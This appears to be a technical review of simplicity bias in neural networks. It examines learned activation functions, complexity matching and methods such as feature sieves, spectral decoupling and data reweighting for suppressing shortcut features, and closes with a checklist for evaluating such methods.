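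### Learning the activation function from data

For most datasets, nobody can work out a suitable activation function by hand. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues searched for one automatically. They represented the activation function as a spline, in this case a chain of straight segments joining about 50 points. Each point can move up or down freely, so the function can become smooth, jagged or periodic. Two nested loops adjust the points:

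1. The inner loop takes a network with new random weights and trains it on part of the training data, keeping the activation function fixed.
2. The outer loop measures the network's loss on held-out data and moves the points to reduce it.
3. The next round uses new random weights and a new split of the data, so the activation function can't adapt to one particular network.

The researchers then froze the activation function and trained new networks with it from scratch. The search selected for low loss on held-out data without considering complexity, which the researchers measured only afterwards, as total variation.

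They first applied this to four standard image datasets, using fully connected networks. When the task was to choose one of ten classes, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. Starting the search from ReLU produced a smooth variant very similar to the widely used GELU. A search that started from a flat line ended with a wave-like function that did about as well.

They then made the networks output each class as a single number, as in the set-up described for house numbers. The images and their classes stayed the same, but the target became harder to fit smoothly. In CIFAR-10, for example, aeroplanes are numbered 0, cars 1 and birds 2, although a car is not halfway between an aeroplane and a bird. The table gives test accuracies in percent for networks with four hidden layers.

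| Activation function | MNIST digits | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on MNIST | 79.7 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 18.2 |
| Learned on clothing | 64.3 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Learned on house numbers | 61.0 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 19.2 |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
| Learned on all four | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

Each learned function beat ReLU on its own dataset, by between 1.2 and 11.2 points. On the other datasets, the functions did worse than ReLU in 8 of 12 cases, and three of the four exceptions were on CIFAR-10, where ReLU did worst. Each dataset seems to need its own amount or kind of complexity, since the functions should have transferred better if the tasks merely needed more complexity than ReLU provides.

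Among the trained networks, the more complex ones were more accurate when the output was a number, but not when it was a class. Teney and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned functions help by overcoming the simplicity bias. But the networks also differed in training time, as the house-number networks did, and on one of their other datasets complexity rose steadily during training. Longer training could therefore have made networks both more complex and more accurate, without the complexity causing the accuracy.

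### Tables of data

Neural networks often do worse on tables of data than boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules. Teney and colleagues suspected that simplicity bias was part of the reason. A small change in one column of a table, such as the day of the week, can change the correct answer abruptly, whereas similar photographs usually have the same label.

They tested this on 16 real classification datasets. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than the trees, but networks with learned activation functions closed the gap, as did tanh networks with a multiplier tuned separately for each dataset. The tanh result is more informative about complexity because the multiplier is a single number that directly controls how complex random networks are. The researchers also divided the learning rate by the multiplier, which should roughly cancel its effect on how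 fast the weights change under the optimizer they used.

The most accurate networks passed each column through its own learned function before combining it with the others, and they were sometimes more accurate than the tree-based models. Their outputs changed sharply along individual columns, as a decision tree's do, which is a kind of complexity that suits tabular data.

The best level of complexity differed between datasets. On a dataset about credit-card defaults, accuracy peaked at low complexity and ReLU did fairly well. On others, accuracy peaked at higher complexity and the learned functions raised accuracy more. Teney and colleagues warn that total variation has a different scale on each dataset, because it depends on how far apart the examples lie. The datasets therefore can't be ranked by the complexity at which accuracy peaked, but networks trained on the same dataset can be compared.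 On many of the datasets, the best networks were more complex than the ReLU networks.

The results on these 16 tabular datasets are stronger evidence than those on modular arithmetic that simplicity does not always help, because nobody designed the datasets to be hard for ReLU networks. But researchers already knew that networks do poorly on tabular data, so the datasets are not a random sample of useful tasks.

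### Algorithmic tasks

The same study includes 22 tasks in which a network with one hidden layer learns an operation on two inputs, such as addition modulo 27. Each network was trained on 80 percent of the possible cases. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function converged about ten times as fast as ReLU networks, with almost no delay between memorizing and generalizing. The learned functions for modular addition looked like sine waves whose frequency varied with the modulus. Huang and Li derive much the same solution from theory.

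Teney and colleagues also learned one activation function on all 22 tasks together. It averaged 61.5 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for ReLU. Functions learned on a single task averaged 54.0 percent across all the tasks, and the individual averages ranged from 22.2 to 80.5 percent.

The paper's text calls the scores of 61.5 and 19.9 percent accuracies, but the figure that reports them describes them as fractions of the best convergence speed or accuracy on each task. ReLU networks could already solve some of the tasks, and on those the improvement was in speed. The gap between the two scores therefore seems to combine faster learning with better generalization, and only better generalization is relevant to whether simplicity helps.

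The networks were also trained without weight decay (here the same as ℓ2 regularization), which can affect when grokking happens, so ReLU networks might catch up under other settings. Some networks with learned activation functions lost test accuracy when training continued, while ReLU networks that had generalized kept theirs. Teney and colleagues do not have an explanation for this difference.

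Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, extended the method to transformers. They replaced the activation functions and sometimes the softmax, the step that determines how much weight each part of the input receives. On the addition of four-digit numbers and on nested modular arithmetic, the new transformers converged two to three times as fast as the ordinary transformer, even though the researchers had tuned the ordinary transformer's learning rate to the highest stable value. On nested arithmetic, both the new transformer and the ordinary one fitted the training data perfectly, but only the new one reached perfect test accuracy.

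These functions were much more specialized than those for the small networks. Many did worse than a standard transformer when Teney and colleagues used them on a different algorithmic task. The gains were small on ordinary language and relatively larger on computer code, and the functions transferred well between the two. Standard transformers thus seem close to a good choice for language but a poor one for arithmetic. These comparisons test how well an architecture suits a task, and a better fit need not mean a preference for more complex functions.

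### When two features predict the label

Both earlier studies also tested whether changing the activation function can change which of two features a network uses. *Neural Redshift* used images that joined a handwritten digit to a band of uniform brightness, called the colour. The network had to output a number proportional to the digit. The colour was also proportional to the digit, except in 3 percent of the training images, where the colour was random. The researchers measured the network's reliance on each feature with a test set in which the other feature was random.

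With small multipliers, networks learned the colour more easily. Accuracy on the digit was highest at a medium multiplier, where random networks had medium complexity, and fell at larger ones. It fell fastest with sine functions, whose complexity also grew fastest. A stronger push towards complexity therefore increased the network's use of the more complex feature only up to a point.

Accuracy here is one minus the average absolute error. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but a network that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.72, because the labels are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Part of the decline at large multipliers could come from erratic outputs, which score worse than a constant output.

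*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* used collages with an MNIST digit in one tile and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other, like those in the effective-degree experiment but with ten classes instead of two. ReLU networks again relied entirely on the digit, and did no better than chance (10 percent) when the digit was random and only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues then learned two activation functions, one using held-out images in which only the digit predicted the label and one using images in which only the photograph did. Each function shifted the network towards the tile that had predicted the label.

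The shift towards photographs was incomplete. The network remained less accurate than one trained on images where only the photograph was informative, and with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit. Limiting the size of the weights in each layer made the effect clearer, while replacing the photographs with house numbers made it weaker.

The held-out images also determined which tile the search favoured. The collages show that an activation function can store a preference for one feature and carry it over to new networks, but not that a general preference for complexity would have made those networks rely on the photograph, because the search could use any property of the photographs that helped.

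### Easier fitting or better generalization?

A check on the clothing pictures suggests that easier fitting accounts for much of the gain on at least one task. Teney and colleagues learned an activation function for the version with a numerical output, but made the outer loop reduce the loss on the training data instead of the held-out data. Networks with one hidden layer then reached 56.7 percent test accuracy, compared with 57.2 percent for the usual method and 53.1 percent for ReLU. So 3.6 of the 4.1 points gained over ReLU could be achieved without using held-out data in the search.

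That means the gain could have come from better optimization. It doesn't settle the matter, because an activation function may fit the training data better by making complex functions easier to reach. All the image and table experiments used early stopping, which keeps the weights from the step with the best held-out accuracy, so the researchers were not comparing interpolating solutions.

Reusing the settings tuned for ReLU is less of a concern, since retuning them for the learned functions could only increase those functions' lead. Choosing the best of several searches also doesn't explain much of that lead, since the average search still reached 56.6 percent accuracy on the clothing task.

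The results on tabular data are harder to attribute to easier fitting of the training data. Teney and colleagues plotted training accuracy against test accuracy and found that networks with learned activation functions reached better combinations of the two than the best ReLU networks. Their accuracy on new data improved more than their fit to the training data would predict.

Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*. They used language models to write the code for new activation functions. They trained small networks with each one on mathematical functions, such as polynomials and waves, over one range of inputs. They then scored the activation function by the networks' out-of-distribution error, meaning their error on a different range of inputs. The table gives losses in thousandths.

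| Activation function | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.5 | 93.1 |
| GELU | 2.0 | 78.8 |
| GELU plus a small sine wave | 1.4 | 54.7 |
| "Turbulent" function with ripples | 3.5 | 29.8 |

The turbulent function had the same training loss as ReLU and about a third of its test loss, so a better fit to the training data can't explain the improvement. The sine wave had lower training and test loss than GELU, so a better fit may explain its lower test loss.

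The turbulent function then failed to generalize well on any of four standard benchmarks, including image classification. Vitvitskyi and colleagues conclude that the search had tailored it too closely to the synthetic tasks. GELU with a milder ripple improved results on a benchmark that tests algorithms on larger inputs than those in training, without losing accuracy on images.

There is therefore good evidence that activation functions biased towards more complex or more periodic functions can improve generalization as well as fitting. It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from complexity. The search in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* could change anything about the activation function that raised accuracy, so higher complexity may have been a by-product. The house-number networks differed in accuracy at equal complexity, so something else changed too. The tuned multipliers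 are better evidence because they were meant to control complexity.

### Match with the target

Teney and colleagues propose a different rule in *Neural Redshift*: a network generalizes best when the complexity that its architecture prefers matches that of the target. Let C(F) be the complexity of the target F. Let c₁ and c₂ be the typical complexities of random networks with two different architectures, and let g be the function that converts these into complexity after training. The rule is then that

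if |C(F) − g(c₁)| < |C(F) − g(c₂)|, the first architecture generalizes better.

A function can match the target's complexity and still predict poorly. In the toy case from the theory section, suppose the target is x + 0.2·sin(πx). The curve x − 0.2·sin(πx) fits the same training points and has the same mean squared slope as the target, but its mean squared test error is 0.08. The straight line y = x is simpler than the target, yet its error is 0.02. Teney and colleagues found a practical version of this problem in modular arithmetic, where some activation functions failed on the harder tasks at every multiplier. They accept that matching the complexity helps but is not enough.

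Under a broader version of the rule, a network generalizes well when its prior over functions gives a high probability to the target or to functions close to it. This is consistent with the Occam bound for arbitrary codes and with all the results above. ReLU networks do well on image classification and badly on modular arithmetic, sine networks do well on modular arithmetic, and functions that change sharply along single columns do well on tables.

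This version is weak because it can explain almost any result after the fact. If an experimenter tries many activation functions and keeps the most accurate one, saying that it matched the target only repeats that it was accurate. The narrower rule has a similar problem because nobody knows g. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the exact complexity after training is usually unpredictable, and in the later study they describe predicting, before training, whether an architecture suits a dataset as an open problem.

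Researchers have correctly predicted some results in advance. Huang and Li argued that sine units should help with modular addition because the task has a periodic structure, and their experiments supported this. Teney and colleagues expected ReLU to do well on image classification and badly on tabular data, numerical outputs and algorithmic tasks, and it did. But these predictions were broad, and several concerned tasks on which networks were already known to struggle.

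The 16 tables would allow a stricter test. An experimenter could estimate each target's complexity from the training labels alone, for example from how often neighbouring examples have different labels. The experimenter would use half the datasets to learn how this estimate relates to the best tanh multiplier, then predict the best multiplier for each of the other datasets before training any network on them. If the predicted multipliers gave no better accuracy than one multiplier for every dataset, the match in complexity would describe past results without explaining them.

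## What follows for suppressing easy features to prevent shortcut learning

A network that takes a shortcut has a prior that suits its training data better than the conditions it is used in. Suppressing the network's easiest features pushes it towards more complex functions. Whether this lowers accuracy, as the experiments on complexity seem to imply, depends on which features are suppressed and what the network learns instead.

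### Four properties that can come apart

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) warn in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* that four properties of a feature don't correspond one to one, though research on shortcuts often treats them as the same.

| Property | How to test for it | A feature with this property that lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Count the straight pieces that the best class boundary needs | A noisy but valid feature with a straight boundary |
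| Learned early | Track the network's accuracy on the feature during training | A strong feature that is no simpler than a weak one |
| Easy to extract | Train a linear classifier to recover it from an early layer | A photograph's content that the final layers ignore |
| Spurious | Check whether it predicts the label in the conditions of use | A code that takes 100 memorized patterns to read |

The second row comes from a model analysed in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* by Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024). The images contain two valid features of the same form, so neither is simpler. The first has strength β_d and appears in every image, while the second has strength β_e and appears in a share α of them. They prove that gradient descent learns the second feature before the first if α^(1/3)β_e > β_d. For example,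 a feature present in one image in eight is learned first if it is more than twice as strong as the other.

Training settings also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026), networks trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and shape later. Adding noise to the images increased their reliance on colour and using smaller batches reduced it, although neither change affected the rule that links colour to the label.

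Later layers can also encode spurious features. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of networks, one on images with a shortcut and one on matching images without it. By making the two share some layers, they could estimate how much each layer contributed to the extra errors caused by the shortcut. The fifth of six blocks in a ResNet-18 contributed 16 percent of what they call spurious feature encoding when the shortcut was a small digit in the corner of a photograph, and 65 percent when it was using a person's gender to predict hair colour. A method that erases features only from the first layers could miss the gender shortcut.

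### A valid feature that lowers accuracy

In the noisy dataset of Shah and colleagues, networks relied on a simple feature that allows at most 95 percent accuracy. Each example has 50 coordinates. The first is the simple feature, which carries no information for a tenth of the examples. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in seven bands, so a boundary that separates them perfectly needs six pieces.

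Fully connected networks reached 94.0 to 94.9 percent accuracy on new examples, and randomizing the simple coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet their training accuracy was 98.4 to 99.9 percent, so they must have memorized most of the examples whose labels didn't match the simple coordinate. They could have predicted those labels from 49 other coordinates. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 percent accuracy.

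Removing a simple and mostly valid feature raised in-distribution accuracy by five points, even though the network then had to learn a more complex function. The dataset is artificial, and few real tasks offer 49 perfect alternatives to such a feature, but the result shows that pushing a network towards complex solutions doesn't always lower accuracy.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for how an easy feature can keep a network from learning others. Let m be the network's output multiplied by the correct label, which is −1 or 1. The usual two-class loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), so each example's effect on the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5. Once an easy feature has brought an example to m = 5, that example contributes about 75 times less to learning every other feature than it would at m = 0. The few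 examples that the easy feature gets wrong still affect the weights strongly, but a network can memorize those.

Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature is also valid on new data, ignoring weaker features may protect the network from overfitting.

### Erasing what early layers can predict

Tiwari and Shenoy's feature sieve attaches a small auxiliary network to a middle layer of the main one and alternates between two tasks:

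1. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer's output. Its gradients don't reach the main network, so it can only find features that are already there.
2. Every so many steps, the auxiliary network stays fixed while the layers below it change until it gives every class the same probability. This erases the features that it was using.

The position and size of the auxiliary network determine how complex the erased features can be. Tiwari and Shenoy choose these settings by validation accuracy, because the simple feature may be the best one.

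The sieve raised in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, from 90.8 to 97.8 percent. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ImageNet networks tend to get wrong, from 24.9 to 40.0 percent.

The gain on another benchmark, Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), is harder to interpret. Each activity in its training photographs has a typical setting, such as rock for climbing, and the setting changes in the test photographs. The sieve scored 72.1 percent and ordinary training 51.9 when a fifth of the test images were used to choose the hyperparameters. But *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) reports 62.0 percent for a carefully tuned ordinary classifier on top of a larger network. Part of the sieve's lead may come from a weak baseline.

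A controlled test shows that erasing one feature doesn't guarantee that the network learns another. Tiwari and Shenoy used the collages of digits and photographs and chose settings that favoured the photograph. The suppression worked, since accuracy based on the digit alone fell from 100 to 48.9 percent, where chance is 50. But accuracy based on the photograph alone rose only from 58.1 to 62.4 percent. On coloured digits, however, the same procedure raised accuracy based on shape from 57.0 to 99.5 percent.

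### Penalizing confident outputs

Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which adds (λ/2)m² to the loss of each example. Without this term, a larger m always lowers the loss. With λ = 0.01, the loss is lowest when m is about 3.4, where the network gives the correct label a probability of 97 percent. If an easy feature makes m too large on some examples and too small on others, the network can then lower the loss by using other features to correct these errors.

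The penalty doesn't remove the easy feature. On coloured digits whose colours were misleading at test time, it raised accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 percent. But when the test images contained only the colour, the penalized network did as badly as the ordinary one, at 9.4 percent. It had still learned to use colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could override them. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test conditions, which they acknowledge is not possible in general.

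This dataset also shows when suppressing an easy feature must lower accuracy. Colour matches the label in 85 percent of the training images and shape in 75 percent, so on new images of the same kind, a network that follows only shape will score about ten points lower than one that follows colour. But when the colours reverse, the shape network still scores 75 percent, while the colour network falls to 10 percent.

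The penalty had a similar drawback on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and very few of the blond people were men.

| Dataset | Accuracy measured on | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | All photographs | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | New photographs | 69.2% | 70.5% |
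| CIFAR-100 | Photographs altered to cause errors | 14.3% | 24.9% |

Blond men make up 0.85 percent of the CelebA training images. If the average reflects that share, the penalized network classifies about 4 more blond men correctly in every 1,000 photographs, and about 33 more of the other people incorrectly. Gender helps predict hair colour in this collection, though it is a poor reason to call someone's hair blond. On the two CIFAR datasets, which had no planted shortcut, the penalty did not hurt performance, and training accuracy stayed the same.

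In Teney and colleagues' 2021 study, spectral decoupling had no effect on collages in which every tile predicted the label, and the network still used only the digit. A likely reason is that the digit predicted the label correctly on every training image, so the network could bring m to its best value with the digit alone. Colour and gender each mispredicted it on some training images, which left errors for other features to correct.

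### Training models to differ

In that study, Teney and colleagues instead trained many small classifiers together and penalized pairs whose predictions depended on the input in the same way. For each classifier, they computed g, the gradient of its highest score with respect to the input features, and they added λ g₁·g₂ to the loss for every pair. If one classifier uses only the first of two features, with g = (1, 0), and the other uses only the second, with g = (0, 1), the dot product g₁·g₂ is 0. If both use only the first, it is 1.

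They tested this on collages of four tiles. The table gives, for each tile, the accuracy of the best classifier when only that tile was informative. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on images in which only that tile predicted the label.

| Informative tile | 32 ordinary classifiers | 96 classifiers trained to differ | Trained on that tile alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
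| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

Ordinary classifiers relied on the digit from every random start. Training with the penalty made classifiers use other tiles, although even the best fell 4 to 7 points short of what the architecture could learn from each tile.

The gains on real photographs were much smaller. On BAR, the best of 64 classifiers improved from 64.9 to 67.1 percent, and spectral decoupling did about as well, at 67.0. Achieving these figures also requires picking the best classifier. Teney and colleagues stress that this can't be done from the training data alone, because the labels in BAR would fit a task about places just as well as one about activities. Their method therefore still needs outside information, but only after training.

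### Penalties that also hit valid features

General penalties on a network's weights can suppress valid features along with shortcuts, as Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* They studied a final layer that combines features known to be valid with others that could be valid or spurious. L1 regularization penalizes the sum of the absolute weights on the uncertain features, L2 penalizes the sum of their squares, and EYE ("expert yielded estimates") combines the two penalties to favour the features experts trust.

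A weight penalty can make a model rely on a shortcut it would otherwise ignore. Suppose the label is U₁ + U₂, the sum of two valid features, and a shortcut S almost exactly equals that sum in the training data. With enough data and no penalty, the model would give S a weight of zero, because S differs slightly from the label. Using the valid features takes two weights of 1, while using S takes only one. The L1 penalty is therefore 2 for the valid solution and 1 for the shortcut, which favours the shortcut. The L2 penalty is smallest for a mixture, with a weight of 1/3 on each valid feature and 2/3 on the shortcut.

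This example contradicts Hong and colleagues' argument that L2 can only shrink a shortcut's weight. So does their own synthetic experiment, in which L1, L2 and EYE all increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when it correlated with uncertain but valid features. The penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with features already known to be valid. They worked less well in a neural network than in a linear model.

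On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the shortcut was to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. Penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on this shortcut also made predictions worse. A version that penalized each feature according to its estimated causal effect did better in the synthetic tests, but it needs a good estimate of which features are spurious.

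### Changing the data instead of the loss

Nguyen and colleagues leave the loss alone and change how often the network sees each example:

1. Train the network for a few passes and record its outputs.
2. Within each class, split the examples into two clusters by output. The cluster with the lower average loss contains the examples that the easy features already explain.
3. Add one extra copy of every example in the other cluster.
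4. Start again from the original weights and train on the enlarged dataset.

This raised in-distribution accuracy for several image classifiers, with plain SGD and with sharpness-aware minimization. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier methods against simplicity bias also raised it, but by less. Their explanation fits the results on Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset: a network that learns the slower features late tends to memorize the examples that need them.

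The method assumes that every label is correct and every feature is valid. If some labels were wrong, the mislabelled examples would end up in the high-loss cluster and the method would duplicate them. The extra copies also add training steps to each pass through the data, so a fair comparison should train the ordinary network for the same total number of steps.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning language models. The researchers trained a model with 70 million weights and used the changes in its loss on each example to identify the hard ones. They then repeated those examples while fine-tuning Phi-2, a larger model, on mathematics. Repeating them improved results on problems like those in the fine-tuning data and on other kinds of mathematics problem. This is good evidence that suppressing simplicity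 bias need not reduce accuracy in language models, but weaker evidence that it prevents shortcut learning. Some problems are hard because they are long or unusual, and extra practice on them may help without discouraging shortcuts.

### What the network learns next

Suppressing the easiest feature may make the network rely on the next easiest. Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which no single feature could separate the classes with a straight boundary. One coordinate had five bands and the others had seven, and networks relied entirely on the five-band coordinate. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in practice, reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another when images contain several.

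How long the suppression lasts also matters. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) suppressed an attention pattern that a language model develops early and uses to track grammatical relations. Suppressing it briefly improved the model, but the model needed the pattern to develop its grammatical abilities. So an easy strategy can compete with better ones for a while and still be necessary later.

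Suppressing an easy feature may also lead a network to learn a worse one. Marty and colleagues studied this with coloured digits from two environments that link colours to labels in opposite ways. Some images also carried a watermark, a column of pixels showing one of 100 random patterns, 50 for each environment. A network that memorizes the patterns can use them to identify the environment and then predict the label from the colour, but this fails in a new environment.

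They compared two situations:

- Three quarters of the images come from one environment and there are no watermarks. Colour predicts the label 75 percent of the time, and shape always does.
- The environments are equally common, so colour alone is useless. Shape predicts the label 85 percent of the time, and the watermark and colour together always do.

The rule for when a complex feature wins is the one given in the theory section: divide the extra bits its description takes by the bits it saves per label. Colour wastes about 0.81 bits per label in the first situation. If the rule for shape takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it wins after about 1,230 examples. In the second situation, shape wastes about 0.61 bits per label. If the rule for watermarks takes 10,000 more bits, it wins after about 16,400 examples. (The description lengths are invented, but the savings per label follow from the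 percentages.)

Small networks behaved much as this account predicts. With more data, they switched from colour to shape in the first situation and from shape to the watermark in the second. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, and real features are rarely as separable as these.

In the first situation, suppressing the easy feature serves the same purpose as collecting more data. In the second, the easiest useful feature is the valid one, and suppressing it would push the network towards the watermark. In both, the training data contain a simple feature that is sometimes wrong and a complex one that is never wrong, so we can distinguish the situations only if we know the conditions in which the network will be used.

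### Why the losses in complexity experiments do not carry over

Large starting weights, initial training on random labels and similar interventions change how a network responds to all its inputs, while suppression targets one feature. A network that ignores colour needs a more complex function to recognize shapes, but it can still give similar shapes the same label. The 29 points that a ResNet18 lost after initial training on random labels therefore don't predict how much a network would lose if colour were suppressed.

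How much suppressing a feature hurts performance on familiar data depends on how much that feature adds to the other features and how well the network learns those others.

| Case | Best possible with all features | Best possible without the easy one | Ordinary network | Network without the easy feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy feature of Shah and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Coloured digits, converted to grey | 85% | 75% | Up to 85% | 73% |
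| Collages, digit erased by the sieve | 100% | At least 95% | 100% | About 62% |

In the first case, the easy feature added nothing to the others and kept the network from learning them. In the second, nearly all the loss comes from the missing information, so no better training method could avoid it. In the third, the photograph contains enough information for at least 95 percent accuracy, which Shah and colleagues reached with another network, so most of the loss comes from the network failing to learn it. The sieve may have damaged early layers needed to classify the photograph, or erased part of the photograph's content along with the digit.

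The complexity experiments still give two reasons for caution. First, ordinary networks do well on image classification because functions that are easy for them often suit the task, so easy features are valid more often than research on shortcuts might suggest. Suppressing them without evidence that they are spurious will probably lower accuracy. Second, methods for suppressing easy features have side effects that could raise or lower accuracy without changing which features the network uses. A sieve changes early weights, an output penalty limits how closely the network fits its data, and extra copies add training steps.

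On the coloured digits, the ordinary network reached 91.1 percent training accuracy, more than the 85 percent it could get from colour alone, so it had memorized some noisy labels. With spectral decoupling, training accuracy was 70.0 percent. The penalty may help partly by reducing memorization.

### Checks for anyone testing a suppression method

1. Show that the target feature is spurious, using data from the conditions of use. Evidence that it is simple or learned early is not enough.
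2. Train a network on data in which the target feature is random. Its accuracy shows how much the other features can achieve.
3. After suppression, randomize each feature in turn in the test data. This shows whether the network dropped the target, what it learned instead, and whether another shortcut took over.
4. Report accuracy on familiar data, on unfamiliar data and for each group of examples, and compare networks with the same training loss.
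5. Tune the ordinary network as carefully as the new method, with the same validation data.
6. Apply the same procedure to a harmless target. The language-model study did this by repeating random examples, and also easy ones, in place of hard ones.
7. Vary the strength and duration of the suppression and the size of the training set, since each can reverse the result.
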